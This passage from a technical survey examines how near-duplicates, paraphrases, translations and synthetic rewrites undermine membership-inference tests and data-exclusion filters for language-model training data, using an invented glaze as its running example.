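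Text with a few edits can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies, but even the GPT-4o paraphrases contributed only about a third as much. The university's own summary, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), does not separate these cases and reports that "modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies.

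### How many near-duplicates a cleaned corpus contains

The effect matters in practice only if real training data has many near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed almost half of the original data using MinHash deduplication.

The researchers picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens that each occurred about 1,000 times in the corpus. They scanned 5% of the corpus for similar sequences and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 further near-duplicates within an edit distance of 14 tokens, and over 20,000 within 50. In the experiments, texts within 14 edits had a ρ of at least 0.6. If the effects add, those 4,000 texts have the same effect as at least 2,400 exact copies, more than twice the roughly 1,000 actual ones. Near-duplicates taken from SlimPajama behaved much like the artificial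 ones, with a ρ of 0.71 within 10 edits and 0.32 at 41 to 50 edits.

Many of these texts come from templates. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for instance, use almost the same sentences with a different name and a few different facts. Others are software licences with small changes in formatting, or excerpts from books.

Some developers go further and delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. For the average sequence in the study, that would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits and 6,000 within 30. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier version of this work with a different model, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye replaced four tokens, spread evenly, in each near-duplicate of a 100-token canary. The longest run that any two versions shared was then about 41 tokens on average, so the rule would usually not have removed them. The AUC was still 0.86, compared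 with 0.90 for exact copies.

These counts are for sequences that the researchers chose because people copy them a lot. The researchers do not expect a random sequence to have many near-duplicates. Still, more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times, so heavily copied text is not rare. A famous page could have thousands of edited copies, but a little-read page about a glaze might have only the supplier's copy.

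### When the page itself is absent

The canary experiments did not test excluded pages. Every canary that had near-duplicates in the training data was also there itself, and ρ measures what the near-duplicates added to that one exact copy. Applying ρ to a page that the developer left out altogether is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because nothing in the mechanism requires the page to be present.

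In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether near-duplicates raise the membership score of an excluded document. They call a text's near-duplicates its family. News stories have natural families because many outlets publish the same story with small changes. The researchers took 200 passages with families and 100 without from CC-News, a public news collection, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model 128 times. Half of the runs included the near-duplicates, and every run randomly included or excluded each passage itself.

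The membership test, LiRA, compares a passage's score with the scores the same passage received in models known to have trained on it and models known not to have. The researchers set its thresholds using models trained on neither the passage nor its family, so that it should wrongly flag 1% of absent passages. When the training data included the family but not the passage itself, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of passages.

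They also tried a simpler test that applies one loss threshold to every passage. The table gives the share of passages it flagged when they set the threshold to allow 5% false positives, first on models trained without the near-duplicates and then on models trained with them.

| Passage in training | Near-duplicates in training | Flagged, threshold set without near-duplicates | Flagged, threshold set with near-duplicates |
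|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% by design | About 0% |
| Yes | No | 34% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 88% | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 17% |

With the first threshold, the test flagged 88% of passages when the model had trained only on their near-duplicates, but 34% when it had trained only on the passages themselves. The stricter threshold reduced false positives to 5%, but the test then missed every passage that was in the training data without its near-duplicates.

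The near-duplicates seem to be responsible, because the first threshold wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the passages that had no family of near-duplicates. Other membership scores also flagged many absent passages, between 58% and 97% at the 5% setting. After removing near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more and retraining, the test still flagged between 92% and 99% of the absent passages whose less similar near-duplicates remained. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the passage had much less effect, with the test flagging 10% of the absent passages.

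These rates come from an experiment where membership was unusually easy to detect. The researchers fine-tuned on a few thousand passages, so each one influenced the model far more than a web page does among trillions of tokens. The experiment shows that near-duplicates can produce a false positive for a text that was never in the data, but it doesn't measure how often this happens after ordinary pre-training.

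### What happens in full pre-training

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, applied five membership scores to Pythia models and got an AUC below 0.6 for almost every kind of text. They suggested that the scores performed poorly partly because the non-members were similar to the training data. On average, 41% of the seven-word runs in held-out biomedical papers and 77% of those in held-out computer code also occurred somewhere in training, even though the makers of the dataset had removed duplicate documents.

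When Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.51 to 0.78 for biomedical papers and from 0.53 to 0.79 for papers from ArXiv, a repository of scientific preprints. They warn against treating this as a better test, because discarding the most similar non-members also makes members and non-members differ in other ways. Still, a test can look good because its non-members are unlike anything in training, which is not true of an excluded page with edited copies all over the web.

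Another of their experiments seems to point the opposite way. They replaced 5% of the tokens in texts from the training data with words of similar meaning and scored the results. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, plain loss flagged only about 2.5% of these edited texts.

The edits themselves probably explain this. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, changed one word in sentences from well-known novels and found that the models assigned the original a higher probability in over 90% of cases, by about 0.4 nats per token. The gap was about the same whether the original had occurred once in the training data or a hundred times, so it reflected the awkwardness of the substitute word rather than memory of the original. The potter's page has no such substitutes, because the potter chose its words.

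Nik Khah's main result limits how far the fine-tuning experiments apply. The training data of the OLMo 2 models is public, so he could count how often each sentence occurred in it. He tested how well the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model distinguished these sentences from ones not in the data. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99, and 0.57 for 100 to 999. These differences are within the noise, so a hundredfold increase in copies had no visible effect. Twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, had an AUC of 0.83, but this is a very small sample, and famous lines might be easy to predict for other reasons.

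Since hundreds of exact copies barely raise a sentence's membership score, a handful of edited copies is unlikely to produce a convincing false positive. The threshold of roughly a thousand copies is not a general rule, because longer texts give a tester more evidence and larger models memorize more. The copy counts also leave out near-duplicates. The corpus certainly contained many copies of one of the novels, but an exact search for a 140-word paragraph from it typically found nothing because the copies differed in punctuation and line breaks. Some of the apparent effect of 1,000 exact copies may therefore come from several thousand inexact ones.

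### Why the stated error rate can be wrong

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can soundly establish a membership test's false-positive rate for a large model. Doing so would require training many models in the same way without the document being tested, which is far too expensive, and outsiders do not know what else was in the training data.

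Near-duplicates add a difficulty that retraining does not solve, because "without the page" describes two situations. In one, neither the page nor its near-duplicates were in training, and the test wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of pages. In the other, the near-duplicates were there, and it flags a share $\beta$. If near-duplicates exist for a fraction $\pi$ of the excluded pages, the real false-positive rate is

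$$(1-\pi)\,\alpha+\pi\,\beta.$$

Testers usually set $\alpha$ with unrelated texts and do not measure $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\beta$ is the 99.7% found for news passages, the real false-positive rate is about 11% when one excluded page in ten has near-duplicates in the data, and about 80% when eight in ten do. With a smaller $\beta$, which is likely after ordinary pre-training, the real rate would be lower but still above the stated 1%.

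This error is especially likely with widely copied hazardous pages. An outsider is most likely to test for a document that is already notorious, and people tend to repost such documents with new headings, corrected spelling or missing paragraphs. A developer that searches for the original will remove it and its exact copies but may miss many of the altered ones. The tester then compares the page with ordinary texts that nobody reposted. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with hazardous documents, so the argument rests on how copying works elsewhere. It does not apply to an obscure page with no copies, but the test is also unlikely to detect such a page when it really was in the training data.

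One remedy is to train the comparison models on the near-duplicates. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried this with passages that had eight near-duplicates each, at an intended false-positive rate of 5%. The actual rate was 70% when the tester knew of only one of the eight, 19% with two, and 6% with four. So the tester needs to find about half of the near-duplicates to get close to the intended rate, which is realistic for a news story but much harder for a page whose copies have spread across the web for years.

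Zhang and colleagues recommend planting canaries in a document before publishing it. The owner picks a code at random from many possible ones and hides it in the page, and a tester can later check whether the model assigns that code a higher probability than the unused ones. This gives a sound error rate because the unused codes show what chance alone would produce. The method can't be applied to a hazardous document that is already in circulation. Even for the potter's page, the supplier's copy would probably include the code, so a positive result would show that the training data contained some version of the page, but not which one.

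### Testing for a family of texts

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined an auditor who accuses a company in court of training on sensitive data. The company could defend itself by showing that the test also flags similar records it never used. They concluded that these tests can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorized but cannot reliably identify which of them it trained on. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed testing for the group instead. The tester specifies a range of similar texts and asks whether the model trained on any of them.

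The near-verbatim definition of membership in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* has a similar effect. Under that definition, a high score for the potter's page would be correct because the definition matches what the test can detect, not because the test has improved.

Tests for families can work well. When the news passages were absent, their scores distinguished models that had trained on the near-duplicates from models that had not, with an AUC of 0.98. In a second experiment, with Wikipedia passages, a fixed threshold detected 88% of the families that were present and wrongly flagged 11% of those that were absent, though the researchers had aimed for 5%. The tester does not need a special score. In their 2024 experiments, Shilov and colleagues found that averaging the scores of all the near-duplicates worked no better than using the canary's score alone, presumably because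 the canary's loss already reflects training on the others.

A positive result for a family doesn't identify which document the developer trained on. If the Tarn Blue family tests positive, the developer may have trained on the potter's page, the supplier's edited copy, or both. Exact copies do leave some extra trace. Among models that had all trained on a news passage's family, the score separated those that had also trained on the passage itself from those that hadn't, with an AUC of 0.75. But that comparison requires models trained on the same family. The tester also has to decide how similar a text must be to belong to the family. If the family is so wide that it includes every page about glazes, the tester learns almost nothing from a positive result.

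Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend that a tester who cannot rule out near-duplicates report on the family and give no verdict on the single document. Determining whether the developer used that exact document requires checking the training data or reliable records of it. For hazardous material, the result for the family is arguably more useful, since an edited copy usually contains the same instructions as the original.

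## How paraphrases and translations teach the same facts

Shilov and colleagues found in their canary experiments that training a model on a paraphrase does little to make it remember the original wording. But paraphrases can teach a fact as well as exact copies do, and sometimes far better. A person who wants to fire Tarn Blue needs the potter's advice about slow cooling, and "bring the heat down gently" is the same advice.

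### Ten copies against ten paraphrases

Chang and colleagues compared exact repetition with paraphrasing by adding invented facts to a model's pre-training data. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the model could not have learned the facts earlier. They then took partly trained versions of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, and resumed pre-training on the usual data with the passages mixed in. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 training steps apart. Another 40 appeared ten times in varying wording, and the last 40 appeared once. The researchers then continued training without the passages to measure forgetting.

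Each passage came with 15 test sentences, and the researchers tracked the log-probability that the model gave to the last few words of each. Five sentences were copied from the passage and tested memorization. Five were rewordings with the same ending, which tested what the researchers call semantic generalization. The other five tested composition by requiring the model to combine several statements from the passage. For the potter's page, a memorization test might be "Tarn Blue cracks unless the kiln cools slowly" and a semantic generalization test "To stop Tarn Blue splitting, let the kiln cool slowly", with "slowly" as the word to predict.

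The rise after each encounter was largest for memorization and smallest for composition. But after training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on sentences from the original passage. Exact copies gave a larger rise at first on all three kinds of test, but the model forgot them faster. By step 2,000, more than 1,000 steps after the last encounter, exact copies and paraphrases had produced about the same gain.

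Forgetting followed a regular curve. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, then

$$R(t_1)-R(t_2)\approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

With $a=0.25$, the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The table gives $a$ for a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens. The batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update.

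| Batch size | Test | Exact copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (as in OLMo's own training) | Memorization | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2,048 | Semantic | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2,048 | Composition | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 128 | Memorization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 128 | Semantic | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 128 | Composition | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At the usual batch size, the model forgot paraphrased facts a little more slowly than facts repeated in exact copies, but this advantage disappeared with small batches. The comparison also used two different sets of 40 passages, which may not have been equally easy to learn. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrases teach facts about as well as exact copies do, but gives only modest evidence that the knowledge lasts longer. If a search for wording removes the copies but misses the paraphrases, a model can still learn the same facts.

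The forgetting curve also suggests when deleting a page will matter. On the semantic tests in the upper half of the table, the extrapolated curve reaches zero after roughly 90 billion tokens for both copies and paraphrases, meaning the model has lost everything it gained. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact if the gaps between encounters exceed a threshold like this, though they warn that the threshold probably differs from fact to fact.

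Suppose 20 pages in a trillion tokens of training data contain advice for potters to cool Tarn Blue slowly, each worded differently. The advice then appears about once every 50 billion tokens. If the developer deletes the potter's page, the gap grows to about 53 billion, which is still short enough for the model to learn the advice. If only three pages contained the advice, the gaps would probably be too long even with the potter's page included, unless one of the pages appeared shortly before training ended.

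The timing of paraphrases in training may also matter. Chang and colleagues found that versions of OLMo from early, middle and late in pre-training gained about the same from each encounter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reused the invented passages and found that later versions learned them less well and lost more of their existing knowledge. They attribute this to the model drawing on a narrower range of its internal memory as pre-training goes on, so that new facts overwrite old ones. When they artificially made the idle parts of that memory more active, learning improved. However, they mixed the passages into biomedical abstracts, whereas Chang and colleagues used OLMo's ordinary data. The disagreement is therefore more relevant to adding facts to a finished model than to a paraphrase in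 the original training data.

### Why varied wording makes a fact usable

A rise in log-probability doesn't guarantee that a model can answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half.

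When each person had a single biography with the facts in a fixed order, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Changing the biographies improved the results, but making the model several times larger or showing it each biography 1,350 times did not.

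| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The proposed explanation is that it depends on which words the model uses to predict a fact. In the fixed-order biographies, the employer always followed the same birth date, city, university and subject, so a model could predict the employer perfectly from those details without connecting it to the person's name. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" supplies only the name, which leaves that model no basis for an answer. When the order and wording keep changing, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer, so the model learns to use it.

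To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to identify facts from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on the employer was only about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it reached 100%. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was right nearly every time as soon as the model had processed the person's name, before any of the facts.

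The same thing could happen with the potter's page. If a model trains only on exact copies, in which the cooling advice always follows a list of ingredients and a firing temperature, it may reproduce the advice at the right point in the page but fail to give it to someone who asks why their bowls cracked. A forum post that starts with the cracked bowls, a tutorial that starts with the kiln and a supplier's note that starts with the glaze would teach the model to connect slow cooling with Tarn Blue. Deleting the page and its exact copies would leave these three texts in the training data, though they do the most to make the fact usable.

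Allen-Zhu and Li report that the basic result also holds with a larger model of a billion parameters and 20 million invented people, and that other researchers later found the same in Llama 7B, a model pre-trained on ordinary text. O'Neill and colleagues saw something similar when their model kept a trace of repeated facts but could not answer questions about them.

A model can also learn to use facts it has seen in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pre-training, rather than adding them afterwards, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, who each had only one fixed biography. In another experiment, they gave some people varied biographies, and accuracy rose substantially for people who still had only one. Ordinary web text contains many questions with answers, and many famous subjects described in different ways,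 so a model trained on it has probably learned to look up facts by name. It may therefore need only one or two descriptions of a little-known glaze, while the models in the basic experiment could not use a description they had seen more than a thousand times.

### Learning about a document from others on the same events

In the case that matters most for exclusion, the model never trains on a document but does train on others that cover the same facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues built a dataset that can be used to test this case. GPT-4o invented 100 events, such as the construction of a moat that absorbs sound, and wrote 15 documents about each: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, company manuals and blog posts. It also wrote questions about them, and the researchers kept the 3,036 distinct questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document.

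They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. In the most relevant version, they held back one document of each style for every event, so the model trained on ten documents about the moat but not on the other five. Its loss on those five fell during the first part of training, then rose as the model began to memorize the ten. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the events improved, with larger gains for larger models. Training on web text alone produced no such gain.

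The models learned this without becoming able to reproduce the held-back documents. Throughout training, they almost never produced the last 50 tokens of a held-back document exactly when given the earlier part. A completion test would therefore have correctly shown no sign of those documents, even while the models' knowledge of the events they describe was improving.

The study's fact sheets listed each event's people, places, dates and causes in outline form. A human reader would probably find this the easiest format to learn from, but the models memorized the sheets without gaining as much on the questions. This result fits the biography experiments. However, there were only about 66 sheets, compared with around 1,000 documents, so the models saw each sheet many more times. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the outline format from the effect of repeating so little text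 so often.

A more serious problem affects the rise in accuracy itself. In another version, the researchers held back a third of the events completely.

| Questions about | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events the model never trained on | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B gained 13.4 percentage points on events covered in its training text and 12.9 on events that weren't, so very little of the gain can come from learning particular facts. Part of it comes from how the researchers produced the wrong answer options. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, including ones that asked for a person's name, and the model often picked it before training. Learning to reject it raises accuracy without teaching the model anything about the events. When the researchers excluded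 cases where the model had simply stopped choosing this phrase, it had corrected 21% of its initial errors on events in training and 19% of those on the other events.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned what this kind of fiction is like, and that their experiments can't isolate the effect of specific facts. Consistent with this, loss on held-back documents fell only slightly further when the model had trained on other documents about the same events. What the models learned from the documents in general still helped them answer questions about unseen ones, much as rewritten murder mysteries helped with other mysteries in the study by Spiesberger and colleagues. The biographies are better evidence that varied text teaches specific facts, because their details were random and a model could not guess them from the style.

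### Test answers that cross from one language to another

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps its content. Allen-Zhu and Li mention, without giving details, that adding French translations of the biographies raised accuracy to about 40%. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, ran a fuller test with three English benchmarks, MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC Challenge (school science) and MathQA (math word problems). They translated the questions and answers into seven languages, trained models on one translation at a time until they had memorized it, and then gave them the original English test. Llama 3 8B scored as follows.

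| Language of the added training text | MMLU | ARC Challenge | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 60.8% | 42.0% |
| English (the test itself) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 73.3% | 94.0% |
| Italian | 79.9% | 79.9% | 93.1% |
| French | 79.2% | 74.9% | 95.1% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 56.2% | 86.6% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 46.2% | 81.7% |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 66.3% | 84.1% |
| German | 65.3% | 61.2% | 88.2% |

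The model trained on the Spanish version of MMLU gained about half as much as the one trained on the English test. On MathQA, where much of the content is numbers that look the same in every language, translations worked almost as well as the original. Results on ARC Challenge were mixed, and training on the Korean version lowered the score by more than 14 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that poor translations caused this. They also suggest that European languages help more with English because they share more word parts with it, but training on German raised this model's MMLU score less than training on any of the Asian languages did.

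A search for the English wording would miss all of the translated training text, and asking the model to recite the English test doesn't detect it either. One check gives a model a test question and measures how much of the list of possible answers it reproduces. For MMLU, the score was 73% after training on the English test and between 2% and 5% after training on a translation, lower than the 10% for the model before either training.

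The higher scores don't prove that the models understood the material. Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, which should have made each question easier for a model that understood it, because the other options were now irrelevant. The contaminated models did badly, apparently because they had memorized every option as a correct answer. This suggests that what transferred between languages was partly a memory of which answers were right. Such a memory makes a benchmark score misleading, but it may be all a person needs from the model to obtain a hazardous fact.

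In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) repeated the experiment with four other models and with Arabic, which has a different script. English MMLU scores rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and from 33.2% to 43.1% for a small Llama model. The other two gained less, and one of them, Gemma, started below the 25% expected from guessing. Abbas and colleagues note that the models trained on more Arabic text also trained for longer, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with the question format. On a second benchmark, where the test supplies a passage containing the answer, some scores rose and others fell.

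### How much ordinary knowledge crosses

These researchers trained their models intensively on the same questions they later asked. A model gets far less practice with a fact that appears on some German web pages, and much less knowledge transfers between languages in experiments closer to that situation.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian. They first removed 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, from the Persian text. If the model could then pick the right answer in Persian, it must have either transferred the fact from English or guessed. To make guessing harder, they used wrong options that were close to the right one, such as other major Iranian cities when the question was where an Iranian was born.

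The strictest removal deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject. Under it, a large majority of the facts the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. Facts were much more likely to carry over if their subject appeared often in the English text. The model did little better than chance on facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English, although it did moderately well on a few of the more famous ones. Oji and colleagues conclude that a fact needs strong coverage in the first language to carry over to the second, and that even strong coverage is often not enough. Far more facts seemed to carry over when the wrong options were random rather than close to the right answer, because the model could then find the answer by association.

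The milder version of the removal deleted only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer, in any of their Persian spellings. This removed 0.61% of the text and still left enough for the model to learn from. A developer's filter could fail in the same way if it deleted every sentence containing both "Tarn Blue" and "slowly" but kept several others that hint at the answer.

Gaber and colleagues' exchange rate of 5.9% between English and Arabic helps reconcile the two groups of results. At that rate, about 17 encounters in Arabic have the same effect as one in English. A few pages in another language would then have no visible effect on how the model answers an English question, while training on a translated test until the model has memorized it could have a large effect.

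### When a filter works in only some languages

Suppose a developer's filter removes 99% of the English pages on a subject and 20% of the German ones. To estimate what is left, let $n_\ell$ be the number of times the model meets a fact in language $\ell$, and let $\tau$ be the value of an encounter in any other language. The effective number of encounters for a question in language $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell=n_\ell+\tau\sum_{m\neq\ell}n_m.$$

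If there were 1,000 English pages and 50 German ones before filtering, 10 and 40 remain. With $\tau=0.059$, the numbers come out as follows.

| Language of the question | Effective encounters before filtering | After filtering | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,003 | 12 | 1% |
| German | 109 | 41 | 37% |

The page counts are invented, and the calculation assumes that encounters add up and count equally in both directions. It also uses a figure for English and Arabic, and more knowledge may transfer between languages as close as English and German. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The filter seems to have worked in English, but much of the knowledge is still there in German.

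The German pages add little to the model's English answers, but this weak transfer between languages protects only against people who ask in English. Anyone can ask in German and have the model translate its answer, which requires skill in translation but no transfer of the fact. A filter is therefore about as good as its performance in the language where it works worst, as long as the model can converse in that language and enough text on the subject exists in it.

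For the same reason, a model that answers a question wrongly in English may still know the fact in another language. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tests for this by asking about each fact both in the language the model learned it from and in another. A model that fails in both never learned the fact, while one that fails only in the second language learned it but could not transfer it. If a model meets 100 facts only in German, then answers 40 correctly in German and 12 of those correctly in English too, its transfer rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. A tester who asked only in English would miss the other 28 facts the model knows.

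No published study seems to have measured how well filters for hazardous content work in different languages. The closest experiment, by Oji and colleagues, removed facts from one language and left them in another, but it used harmless facts and a small model. Hazardous technical details are presumably more like the rare subjects in that study than famous ones such as Einstein. If so, a detail that survives filtering in only one language will often not transfer to others, and the developer will find it only by checking in that language.

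### When developers do the paraphrasing

Besides the paraphrases that other people post on the web, developers now make enormous numbers of their own by having a language model rewrite web pages before another model trains on them. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call such rewrites a standard ingredient of pre-training data. In their experiments, each rewrite turned a web page into a mathematical exposition, a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two other common instructions, to rewrite a page in clear prose like Wikipedia's and to recast it as a conversation of questions and answers.

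Developers produce rephrased web text in large quantities. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced FinePhrase, a dataset with 486 billion tokens of it. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text for Arcee's model Trinity Large, plus another trillion tokens of synthetic text in various languages. The whole training mix was 20 trillion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that research organizations, including xAI and the developers of Kimi, are spending heavily on ever larger collections of this kind.

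Developers paraphrase training text because good web text is running short and models learn more from new versions of a text than from repeats. Allen-Zhu and Li had recommended rewriting for this reason, especially for rare but important facts, and noted that a small model can do it without having learned the facts. Roberts and colleagues tested the idea by training a model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, having it rewrite that text, and training a new model of the same size on a mixture of the two. The new model did better than the best one trained on the original text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Since the rewriting model was trained only on those 5 billion tokens, the improvement can't have come from outside information. This is good evidence that models learn more from varied text than from repeated text in pre-training, although the experiment measured how well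 they predict general text and did not test particular facts.

A model can learn the content of the potter's page from a rewritten version without being trained on the page's own wording. Suppose a data company collects web pages, including the potter's, rewrites them as tutorials and sells the result. A developer who buys the tutorials and searches them for runs of words from the page will probably find none. The developer can then report in good faith that the page is absent, even though one of the tutorials explains how to cool Tarn Blue. The developer could avoid this problem by checking its list of excluded documents against the pages that were rewritten, but only if the data company kept those pages or at least recorded which page each tutorial came from.

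Even that check would miss anything the rewriting model added itself. Roberts and colleagues note that some developers prompt the rewriting model to improve poor pages with its own knowledge. In one of their experiments, the rewriter was SmolLM2, which had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained. Training a new model only on the rewrites instead of the original pages cut its loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte, and on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80. The researchers take this as a sign that the new model was learning these skills from SmolLM2 through the rewrites. The change of format probably helped too, since one of the four styles was a mathematical exposition. But if a rewriting model does pass on its knowledge, a developer could remove every page that mentions slow cooling, and the rewriter could add the advice back when it improves a page about kilns.

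## Why membership scores can stay low after the facts are learned

Suppose the developer deletes the potter's page and every edited copy of it, but several forum posts that explain slow cooling in different words stay in the training data. The model learns from those posts that Tarn Blue cracks in a fast-cooling kiln. A tester then gets a low membership score for the potter's page, which is correct because the page was not in the data. But if the tester concludes from this score that the model doesn't know about slow cooling, that is a false negative about its knowledge.

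A membership score can stay low after a model has learned the facts because the score usually averages over every token in a page, and few of those tokens carry the facts that matter.

### Ten fact tokens in a page of a thousand

An illustration with invented numbers shows how small the effect can be. Suppose the potter's page is 1,000 tokens long and ten of them carry facts that a model could not guess from the context, such as "slowly" in the sentence about cooling. At first the model gives the right token a probability of 4% in each of these ten places. Training on the forum posts cuts the loss there by 3 nats per token, which multiplies the probability by about 20 and brings it to 80%. If nothing changes at the other 990 tokens, the page's average loss falls by only

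$$\delta=\frac{10\times 3}{1000}=0.03\ \text{nats}.$$

Whether a tester can detect this depends on how much comparable pages differ from one another. If their average losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and learning the facts shifts the average without changing the spread, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.3$, the AUC is 0.53. A page whose facts the model has learned would score above a comparable page whose facts it hasn't learned only 53% of the time. The result changes if more of the page consists of facts.

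| Fact tokens per 1,000 | Fall in average loss | AUC | Flagged at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 37% |

A spread of 0.3 is realistic for some collections. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, plain loss had an AUC of 0.519 for a shift of 0.0221 nats per token, which implies a spread of about 0.33. Other texts vary much more. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* reports a gap of 0.254 nats and an AUC of 0.54, which imply a spread of about 1.8. At that spread, the ten facts would give an AUC of 0.505.

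The loss on the other 990 tokens can also change. Memorization depends much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning, but paraphrases in the canary experiments by Shilov and colleagues added between 13% and 34% as much memorization as exact copies. Training on similar documents also lowers a page's loss, and for the scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, this effect was larger than the 0.03 nats that the ten facts contribute here. A tester who noticed a 0.03 rise in the membership score could not tell whether it came from the facts, a few shared phrases or training on other documents about the subject.

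A close reference model makes small shifts easier to detect. With the best possible reference in the OLMo 2 experiment, the scores of documents left out of training had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so a shift of 0.03 would give an AUC of 0.76. But to get this result for the potter's page, the tester would need a reference trained on the same data without the forum posts, which no outsider has. The tester might also take the higher score as evidence that the developer had trained on the page itself.

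### Scoring only some of the tokens

The tester could avoid the dilution by scoring only the ten fact tokens, whose average loss falls by the full 3 nats. An average over ten tokens varies more from page to page than an average over a thousand, but even if the spread were 1.5 nats, five times as large as before, the AUC would be 0.92. However, the tester would have to know which tokens carry the facts. The score would also become a test of whether the model knows the facts and only weak evidence of membership, since training on the forum posts could raise it as much as training on the potter's page would.

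Existing methods that select tokens automatically were designed for a different purpose. A common one, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens in a text, often the bottom fifth. The token "slowly" may be in that group when its probability is 4%, but not after the model has learned the fact and the probability has risen to 80%. Another improbable token then takes its place in the average, so the score leaves out much of the 3-nat improvement. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also argues that averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal. Its method, designed for fine-tuned models, concentrates on places where the model's top prediction is wrong. A model that gives "slowly" a probability of 80% predicts it correctly, so this method would miss the evidence that the model has learned the fact.

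Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 membership tests on the OLMo 2 models, using members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Detection improved as the models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, but not from 13 to 32 billion. Shi and colleagues note that most of these tests depend on exact wording rather than meaning. Since the tests perform poorly even on texts that were in the training data, they are unlikely to do well when the training data contained the same facts only in other words.

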